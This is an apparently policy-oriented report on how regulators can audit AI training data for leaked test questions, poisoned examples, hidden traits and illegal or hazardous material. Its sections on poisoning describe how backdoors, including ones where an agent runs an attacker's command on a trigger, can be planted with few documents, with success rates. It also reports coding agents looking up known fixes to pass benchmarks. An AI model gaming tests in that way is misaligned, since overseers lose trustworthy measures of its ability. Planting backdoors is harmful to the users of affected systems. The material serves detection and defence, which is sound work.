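Suppose a question has 40 words after normalisation, and a website has copied it with the 13th, 26th and 39th words changed. The longest unchanged stretch is 12 words, so no run of 13 words in the copy matches the original. Of the 33 runs of eight words, 15 still match, or 45 per cent. But short runs also match unrelated text. If the examiner keeps common words, the eight-word run "which of the following is the most likely" will match many other exams.

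| Rule for flagging the question | Copy with three changed words | Unrelated exam sharing one eight-word phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Any run of 13 words | Missed | Correctly ignored |
| Any run of 8 words | Found | False match |
| At least 20 per cent of 8-word runs | Found | Correctly ignored |
| At least 80 per cent of 8-word runs | Missed | Correctly ignored |

The third rule looks best here, but it would miss a copy with one word in every eight changed. A rule that requires a 13-word match would also miss any question with fewer than 13 words.

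Published results depend heavily on the matching settings. *QCBench* (2025), a chemistry benchmark, flagged 26 of its 350 questions when it accepted loose matches and 13 when it required close ones. Xu and colleagues match runs of 50 characters, and call a question clean if the overlap is below 20 per cent and dirty if it is 80 per cent or more. Some of the questions they called dirty matched documents unrelated to the test. A regulator should try several settings and have someone read a sample of the matches from each. A developer that reports a single figure should have to state the run length and threshold used to produce it.

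In 2020, OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for test questions by searching for matching runs of 13 words, a method developers still use. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied it to 12 tests and found matches for fewer than 0.3 per cent of the questions in nine of them. *FLUX* (2026) used a similar method on about 62 million documents and flagged 243, or 0.0004 per cent. The flagged documents matched 322 items from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions. If all of those were test questions, about 2 per cent of the test had leaked. To judge a score, the regulator should therefore ask for the share of questions affected rather than the share of documents.

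### Paraphrases, translations and solutions

Deleting exact copies leaves a lot behind. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads, material distilled from other models and synthetic data. To find these, an examiner can search by meaning with an embedding model, which produces the lists of numbers described earlier. The similarity of two passages with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

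cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

and it is close to 1 when the passages mean nearly the same thing. A model trained on many languages can also match a question with its translation. The examiner should search for the solutions separately, because a web page may give the answer without the question.

The largest such search so far is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that would teach a model to solve a test question even though the wording differs. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already filtered out exact and near-exact copies. They embedded all of its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data. For each test question, they took up to 100 of the closest matches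 from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each match was a true duplicate. A stronger model then rechecked the matches that the first model had accepted.

They found duplicates for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. The 13-word method would have removed 6.1 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 per cent of the MBPP ones. All the standard filters together would have removed 10.9 and 0.6 per cent.

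Similarity alone could not replace the judge, because between 15 and 40 per cent of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were not duplicates. But in a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge missed up to 30 per cent of one kind of duplicate and wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates. With 500 candidates per question, that upper error rate would produce about 27 false duplicates for each question before the second check. The MBPP result is still reliable, because about 40 per cent of the sampled close matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure depends more on the second check, and a regulator should have people confirm a sample of the final pairs before relying on a figure like this.

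Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight chips, which would cost about $770 at $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate, embedding a 10-trillion-token corpus would cost about $120,000, plus the cost of the judging. Embedding a 1 per cent sample would cost far less, but if a question appears in five documents, the sample will include none of them about 95 per cent of the time.

One objection is that much of this "contamination" is ordinary learning. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programming courses teach. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this objection by training models on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, accuracy on the other half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, while accuracy on a related detective test barely changed. This suggests the model had learned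 the benchmark's style of puzzle more than general reasoning. When they mixed in duplicates at a rate estimated from the real data, accuracy on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates.

Those numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on the detective test, so that test could hardly have detected a general improvement. On logic puzzles, the reworded duplicates raised scores little or not at all. Duplicates of MBPP raised the score on a different programming test from 55 to 67 per cent, which looks like real learning. A regulator can therefore treat semantic duplicates as a reason to retest a model, but should not subtract a standard number of points from its score.

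### How much of the score comes from the leak

Once the examiner has a list of leaked questions, the usual next step is to compare the model's score on those with its score on the rest. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 200 overlap with the training data. The model gets 90 per cent of those right and 70 per cent of the other 800:

(200 × 0.90 + 800 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 74 per cent.

The headline score is 74 per cent and the clean score is 70 per cent. The 20-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about five points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It may still have nothing to do with contamination, because websites tend to copy well-known questions, and these may be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

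The regulator needs to know how the model would have scored on the 200 leaked questions if it had never seen them. If that score is x, contamination added 0.2 × (90 − x) points to the headline score. With x at 70, it added four points. If the leaked questions were unusually hard and x is 50, it added eight. If they were easy and x is 90, it added nothing, and the clean score of 70 understates the model's ability.

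Freshly written questions can estimate x. Experts write a new question to match each of the 200 leaked ones in subject, format and difficulty, and another 200 to match a random selection of the clean ones. Say the model scores 78 per cent on the first new set and 68 on the second, a drop of 12 points from the leaked questions and two from the clean ones. Since leakage can't explain the drop from the clean questions, it suggests that the new questions are slightly harder. That leaves about 10 points due to contamination on the leaked questions, or two points on the overall score. The corrected overall score is 72 per cent.

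With sets of this size, the margin of error on those 10 points is also about 10 points, so the regulator would want more new questions before making an accusation. It can also give the leaked and clean questions to an older model, trained before the test was published. If that model shows the same 20-point gap, the leaked questions are probably just easier.

Matched questions can't detect whether the training data taught the model the benchmark's style of puzzle, because the model will do well on new puzzles in that style too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a different test of the same skill, on which the model scores well above chance. Familiarity can raise scores on programming tests too. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) distinguishes remembering a particular fix from knowing some software projects much better than others. Either could produce a high score that would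 not carry over to a company's private code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that models do worse on a private set of commercial code, though that code may also be harder.

The most direct test is to delete the leaked text and train the model again. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* did this with a model of 1.34 billion parameters, which needs only a few hundred chip-hours by the formula given earlier. Retraining the 200-billion-parameter example would cost around $13 million. Deletion also has to be thorough. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed exact copies of texts that a model could complete from memory, then retrained it. The retrained model could still complete 40 per cent of those texts, often because near-duplicates remained.

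### Leaks outside the pretraining corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues found their worst case of leaked test questions in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, which a search of the pretraining corpus alone would have missed. The data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test on which Olmo 3's developers reported scores. The model scored 28.4 per cent on the test before reinforcement learning and 32.9 per cent after it, a rise the researchers attribute to the leaked puzzles. The developers have since fixed the error. The dataset had only 169,000 prompts and took up less than half a gigabyte, so anyone with a copy could have checked it in minutes. Examiners should start with fine-tuning sets and reinforcement-learning tasks, which are small and come late in training.

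Test questions are harder to trace in synthetic data. A developer may ask another model to write thousands of practice problems and include a few benchmark questions in the prompt as examples. The resulting problems can closely resemble the test questions without sharing any long phrases with them. The regulator should search both the synthetic data and the prompts used to generate them. Olmo 3's pretraining data contain relatively few deliberate rewordings, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect higher rates of duplication in the closed datasets of leading companies.

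Some models find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search the web while answering medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older exam-based test, the main agent retrieved a page that gave the answer, and it got about 95 per cent of those questions right. The researchers estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 points, but they used a set of 149 questions and assumed that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. With only 77 questions in the group without leaks, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

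Programming tests offer clearer evidence, because researchers can run them with and without access to the answers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, exam
ines 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real bugs that programmers have already fixed. Jain works for Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. In 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the agent had looked up the known fix, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's stored history. When Cursor removed that history and blocked most internet access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

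Discarding every success that used a known fix would have left Opus with about 32 per cent, far below the 73 per cent it reached without access to the fixes, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Transcripts show how often a model finds the answers, but only a rerun in a sealed environment shows how much its score depends on them. Some testers already seal their environments routinely. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs with no network access and all later project history deleted.

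### Marker strings

Benchmark authors sometimes put a long random marker, called a canary string, in their files. Developers are supposed to delete any document that contains it from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, introduced the idea in 2022, and other benchmarks copied it. A regulator with a search index of the training data can look up every known marker in seconds. If a developer claims to filter by marker, the search should return no matches.

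The marker system depends on everyone's cooperation. A student who pastes a question into a forum will leave the marker out, and so will most translators. Developers can also ignore the marker. According to the LessWrong post *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench marker, and Google has confirmed that it filters by the text of benchmark questions instead. In the comments, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini called this the stronger method because it catches questions whether or not a marker is present. The post's author replied that it leaves in other material about the tests that a marker would have caught. Each method catches material the other misses, and a developer can easily use both.

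A model that reproduces a marker was not necessarily trained on the test, because the string also appears in blog posts about markers. With the training data, an examiner can open the documents that contain the string and check whether they include the test or only discuss markers. Regulators that write their own tests could put a different marker in each copy they send out, so they could tell whose copy had leaked if its marker turned up in a training set.

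### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The tasks came from 12 public software projects, whose code and release notes many developers use for training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

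OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and judged that flaws made 59.4 per cent of them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. These make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model without inside information is unlikely to score above 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the software's later release.

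This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but measuring how many points each model gained would require the kind of comparison described above. Companies can check one another's models for recall without seeing any training data, but finding none is much weaker evidence that a model had not seen the tasks. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found almost no recall in models fine-tuned from heavily contaminated ones.

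OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice on 8 July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, mostly because of faulty tests or unclear instructions. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A regulator that names a public benchmark in a rule should expect to replace it within a year or two.

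### What a regulator can conclude and order

If the data are genuine, a confirmed match shows that the model's training data contained the question, but it is little evidence that the developer intended this. Xu and colleagues found that many leaks came from blogs and papers that quoted a question as an example, or from quizzes that reused it. A finding of no matches applies only to the datasets searched and the methods used, so the regulator should record both with the result.

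Developers do not always check their training data for test questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 91.3 per cent on 49 mathematics problems drawn from research papers posted in June 2026, the last month its training data cover. Anthropic had not checked for overlap and wrote that "some contamination cannot be ruled out". Looking for 49 abstracts with a search index would take a few minutes. An authority could reasonably demand such a search for every test that a developer cites in a safety assessment, along with a list of the leaked questions and the score without them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argued for routine reporting of this kind.

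The remedy for a contaminated score depends on how the developer used it. If the score appears only in advertising, a correction is enough. If the developer relied on it to show that a model is safe or competent, the authority should disregard the result until the developer has repeated the test with new questions. A refusal test needs new scenarios as well as new wording, because a model can learn the style of the old requests. For agents, the new test should also run in a sealed environment, unless it measures web research skills.

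Deleting the leaked questions from the training data helps only with the next model, since the existing one has already been trained on them. Retraining a large model to correct a test score would rarely be proportionate, because a new test costs much less. Someone other than the developer should supply the new questions and keep them private. Even running them through the developer's servers can expose them, so the AI Office should use its power to have logging switched off during the test.

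## Looking for poisoned data and hidden training aims

Test questions usually get into training data by accident, but people add poisoned examples deliberately, to change how the model behaves, and try to make them look ordinary. An outsider might plant them on websites that developers download, or a contractor might add them to a fine-tuning set. A developer could also secretly train its own model to favour a company or a government. Unlike someone checking for leaked test questions, an examiner looking for poisoned examples often doesn't know their wording or their intended effect.

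A few poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor because little else in the data contradicts them. Each training step makes the model slightly more likely to produce the text it has just processed. If the same kind of text always follows a rare phrase, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase, and billions of documents without the phrase do little to change that. The phrase then triggers the backdoor, and ordinary tests don't reveal it because they don't contain the phrase.

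### The 250-document experiment

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of text in a large corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

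The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

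The planted behaviour was harmless: after a trigger phrase, the model should produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ).

Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for random text. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. It rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The largest model was no better protected, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

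Experiments that used less compute, on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, gave a similar result for a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The team also tried a worse behaviour, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

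If 250 documents were also enough for the 10-trillion-token corpus used as an example above, the poison would make up about four in every hundred million tokens. The corpora in the experiment were far smaller than that. The experiment also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that normally follows. Further training on clean data did slowly weaken the German backdoor. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples.

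### What later experiments changed

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, then put the models through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the most effective version, when the trigger was present, the model with 0.6 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13 per cent of test prompts. The figure rose to 52 per cent for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 93 per cent for the one with 4 billion. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

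That result required poisoning 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. With a less effective trigger, the backdoor worked on 20 per cent of prompts with the same number of poisoned documents and on 1.4 per cent with 2,500, in a single training run. A regulator should not assume that 250 documents are enough for every kind of backdoor.

An attacker must also get the documents through the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted as public comments on web pages, using simulated posts. They detected comment sections on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and filtering kept 5.5 per cent of those:

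0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Clean fine-tuning left about 40 per cent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, possibly because ordinary fine-tuning conversations can correct a general preference but never contain the trigger of a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changes with model size and during training, which is another reason to distrust any single threshold.

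Some deliberate poison has already reached public web archives. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, the programs that collect training data (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026). From January to June 2026, the public archive Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three websites running such tools. Only 14 came from a service designed to poison models, and the rest came from "tarpits", which waste a crawler's time with endless generated pages. The 14 documents were not built around one repeated trigger, so the 250-document result does not apply to them. The researchers found one tarpit page in two earlier crawls, which covered 443 million documents of the FineWeb corpus.

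### Checking sources, dates and duplicates

Zhang and colleagues found these documents by collecting web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and looking them up in the archive's index. They then opened the stored pages and found that five of the eight addresses had none of the tools' output in the archive. The timestamp of the page in FineWeb matched the archive's record to the second, which showed that both came from the same download.

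An examiner can do all this with the data and its download records, without the model. The check produces few false alarms if the examiner reads the matching pages, but it finds only sources that somebody already suspects. Datasets sometimes list web addresses whose owners have let them lapse, and a new owner can put anything there. To find more suspect sources, the examiner can compare the date when an address changed hands with the date when the developer downloaded the page.

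Searches for duplicates also need only the data, and they work when an attacker reuses text. One tarpit served the same pages under many addresses, so its 179 stored captures contained only 55 distinct documents. The poisoning service and the other tarpit wrote new text for almost every request, so removing duplicates would have eliminated only 16 of their 525 captures. Fingerprints of known poison also fail when the text is new each time.

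Anomaly detection looks for documents that differ from normal ones, but the poisoning service's output is mostly similar to normal documents. Its text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for the web pages in FineWeb, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would rate it as more normal than real web pages. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of the service's code, and they found errors such as broken logic in 66.5 per cent of the files. Yet a standard set of code filters removed only 6.4 per cent of the service's files, compared with 5.0 per cent of ordinary files from GitHub, which is barely better than deleting files at random.

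Checking whether documents are correct would be more useful, but it is hard to automate. The three human checkers' agreement scored 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels. A regulator could run and test code automatically, but people would still need to check a sample of the factual text.

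### Statistical signatures and suspected triggers

Statistical methods look for a group of examples that share some hidden feature. In a common version, called spectral signatures, a model turns each example i into a list of numbers rᵢ. The software finds the direction v in which the examples vary most, and scores each one by

sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²,

where r̄ is the average. If the poisoned examples form a small cluster away from the rest, they get the highest scores and the examiner can remove them. This takes the data and some model to produce the numbers, which need not be the model under investigation.

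These methods can fail completely. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created fine-tuning data that gave models a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, although the text had no obvious connection to it. They tried 11 defences that work on the data, including spectral signatures and three related methods, and none reliably removed the effect. A language model given an exact description of how the data was made could not filter it out, and having another model reword every answer did not help either. Simpler checks, such as comparing word frequencies with those in a clean dataset, did stop older kinds of poisoning.

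The test put methods that look for outliers at a disadvantage, because in most of the experiments every example was poisoned, leaving no clean majority to compare with. The team also trained a classifier to sort examples into five kinds, one clean and four with different hidden preferences, and it was right about 30 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. That is too inaccurate for picking out individual examples to remove. But if an examiner ran the classifier on 2,000 examples of one kind, it would pick the right kind about 600 times instead of the 400 expected by chance, a gap that luck would almost never produce. Recognising a bad dataset can therefore be much easier than finding the bad examples in it, provided that the examiner has samples of the same poison to train the classifier on.

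False alarms are a serious problem for methods that judge single examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned pairs of images and captions. On clean data, the filter removed 5 to 10 per cent of the examples from single sources and 20 per cent of a mixed collection. A developer might accept losing that much data, but a regulator could not investigate that many flagged examples.

Searching for a suspected trigger is much more precise, and it needs only the data and a search index. If the trigger phrase also occurs in 50,000 harmless documents, 250 poisoned ones would be about one match in 200. The examiner can then compare what follows the phrase in each document, which would cost about $170 at the price given earlier for a language model to read short extracts.

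It is hard to know which trigger phrase to search for. Hu and colleagues showed that a trigger can be ordinary text, which would not stand out in a list of rare strings. They also cite research in which the trigger never appeared in the training data, so even a search for the right phrase can find nothing.

### From a bad answer back to the documents

If a model has already done something suspicious, training data attribution can in principle identify the documents responsible. The method tries to work out how the output would change if a given document had not been in the training data (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024, *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*).

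The most accurate approach is to retrain the model many times on different parts of the data. One such project trained more than 100,000 small networks, which is out of the question for a large language model. A much cheaper approach looks for documents that the model represents in a similar way to the output, but a similar document need not be the cause. The third approach, influence functions, estimates the effect of removing document i as proportional to

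g_qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the document's gradient, the direction in which training on it pushes the model's weights. The gradient g_q is the direction that most changes the output in question, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A document scores high if it pushed the weights in a direction that made the output more likely.

A regulator needs both the data and the weights to use this approach. Computing a gradient for every document costs about as much as training the model once, or around $13 million for the 200-billion-parameter example. By the same calculation, a fine-tuning set of 4.5 billion tokens would cost about $6,000, which a regulator could easily afford. Cheng and colleagues estimate that storing compressed gradients for 60 billion text sequences would take about one petabyte (1,000 terabytes).

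Accuracy is the bigger uncertainty. Compressing the gradients loses information, and as of 2024 nobody had measured how much this reduced accuracy on the largest models or developed a good way to measure it. The researchers expected that year that efficient and accurate attribution for those models would take two to five years. Influence functions also cannot properly handle multi-stage training, which developers use for nearly all commercial models. Because nobody has measured detection or false-alarm rates at this scale, an authority should use attribution to choose documents for closer examination, not as proof of what caused an output.

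### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All these methods depend on the data containing something an examiner could recognise. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too (experiment summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*). Harmful dispositions can pass from model to model in the same way.

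The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in this case, a single, sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Many developers train new models on the output of their older ones, so this condition is realistic.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA. Instead of changing a whole weight matrix, LoRA adds a correction

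ΔW = BA,

where B and A are two much thinner matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer puts before a conversation. One student named wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, and in about 1 per cent under a different one.

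*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the link with LoRA was only part of the explanation. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time with LoRA at rank 1, and 3 per cent when all the weights were trained. But other ways of limiting how far the weights could move also strengthened the effect, as did adding more unique examples. Training all the weights took far more data than low-rank training to pass on the preference, but large developers have a great deal of data.

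Even careful reading of such data cannot show that it is safe. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about standard audits of training data. But Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of a hidden preference in data like that of Draganov and colleagues, where the teacher wrote ordinary answers instead of numbers.

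A regulator can get further by asking which model generated the data and then testing that model. Egan and colleagues also offer a way to look for an unknown trait. They fine-tune copies of the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes differ between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

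û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to skills that some datasets teach more than others and keeps what they all teach alike. The researchers then push the model further in the resulting direction and see what it starts talking about. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this revealed the animal preferences without anyone saying what to look for. The procedure produces a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so an examiner has to judge whether the change in behaviour means anything. The examiner also needs the datasets and the base model, and could not replace the procedure with tests of the finished model alone.

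### Auditing games

The best-known evidence that access to training data helps comes from an auditing game that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams to discover it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model through an API did not. Because the successful team had the weights as well as the data, the comparison does not show how much the data contributed.

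A later experiment separated the two. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 investigate eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five benign ones. Each malicious dataset had passed content moderation, because no single example looked harmful. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score.

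| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions and tests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
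| All of these except the standard test | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The data helped the agent most in choosing what to ask. In one case, the model gave harmful answers only if the user wrote in a cipher. The agent learned the cipher from the training examples, asked a dangerous question in it, and decoded the reply. Someone with only API access would have had to guess that a cipher existed. Similarly, the fine-tuning data show which system prompt to test on the student that named wolves under one prompt and not another.

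The exact percentages are imprecise because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of innocent models, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means a single mistaken audit. That explains how adding one tool could raise detection from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent at that rate, but make almost no difference at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Some false alarms also had a real basis, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Combining ten audits gave steadier results. When the agent could only examine the data and question the models, it detected 49.4 per cent of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for single audits.

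The agent caught subliminal learning least often of the eight attacks. When it did, it was often because the prompts were worded suspiciously, and it found nothing revealing in the numbers. Draganov and colleagues also audited their finished models by questioning them, and sometimes found that something was wrong. This worked less well when the hidden preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Before and after a suspicion

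A regulator with no specific suspicion learns the most from fine-tuning data. At the reading price used above, a language model could read the start of every example in a set of 40,000 for less than $150, and an auditing agent could then test the developer's model on whatever looked odd. In the pretraining corpus, the regulator can check risky sources, but a clean random sample does almost nothing to rule out 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

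An incident changes this, because it gives the examiner a phrase, an output or a date to search for. Once the examiner has a set of suspected documents, the developer can test whether they cause the behaviour. For fine-tuning data, it can repeat the training with and without them. For pretraining data, doing this with a small model may be enough, since Souly and colleagues found that similar numbers of poisoned documents worked on models of widely different sizes. By the formula given earlier, training a model with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens takes about 24 chip-hours, or around $50. If the backdoor appears only in the copy trained on the suspected documents, they can produce it. If it appears in neither copy, the documents may still have affected the large model, because the more dangerous backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments grew stronger with model size.

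Source records may then show how the documents got into the data, but rarely who wrote them or why. If the developer itself is the suspect, the examiner also has to compare the data with the fingerprints recorded during training, to rule out that the developer altered it before handing it over.

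## Finding hazardous material and gaps in coverage

A dataset may contain material that nobody should have collected, such as pictures of child abuse, or that the developer promised to remove, such as text useful for making weapons. It may also fail to cover some of the conditions in which people will use the system. An examiner can search for unwanted material directly, but can find gaps only by comparing the data with those conditions.

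### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of links to about five billion captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the dataset for child abuse images in September 2023, after another researcher noticed suspicious keywords in image descriptions.

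Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods. Cryptographic fingerprints found exact copies of known illegal images, and perceptual fingerprints, computed with Microsoft's PhotoDNA tool, also found altered copies. Both methods need a database of known images, maintained by non-profit organisations that handle reports of child abuse. To find images missing from those databases, Thiel used classifiers and a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the images most similar to a given one.

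Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view any abuse content. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where possible. A regulator could use a similar arrangement. The developer would compute the image fingerprints on its own machines and a child-protection organisation would compare them with its database, so the regulator would never have to hold an illegal image.

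The search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media. That is about one suspected image in 1.5 million, so a random sample would need about 4.6 million pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. The true number may well be higher, since fingerprint matching detects only images that have already been identified.

LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it offline. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports that LAION later published a new version without thousands of the links. But LAION distributed only links, so it could not delete pictures that developers had already downloaded or change models already trained on them. An examiner therefore needs to check the developer's stored image files as well as its list of links. Other public image datasets also need checking, since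 the Stanford team scanned only LAION's.

### Filtering out weapons knowledge

Hazardous text about weapons is harder to define than an illegal picture, because much of it is ordinary science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searched the training data for those terms and let through, without further checks, any document that contained too few of them, about 92 per cent of the total. A small classifier could then check the remaining documents and clear the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed all the remaining documents, or 8.4 per cent of the main pretraining documents.

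The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. In a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

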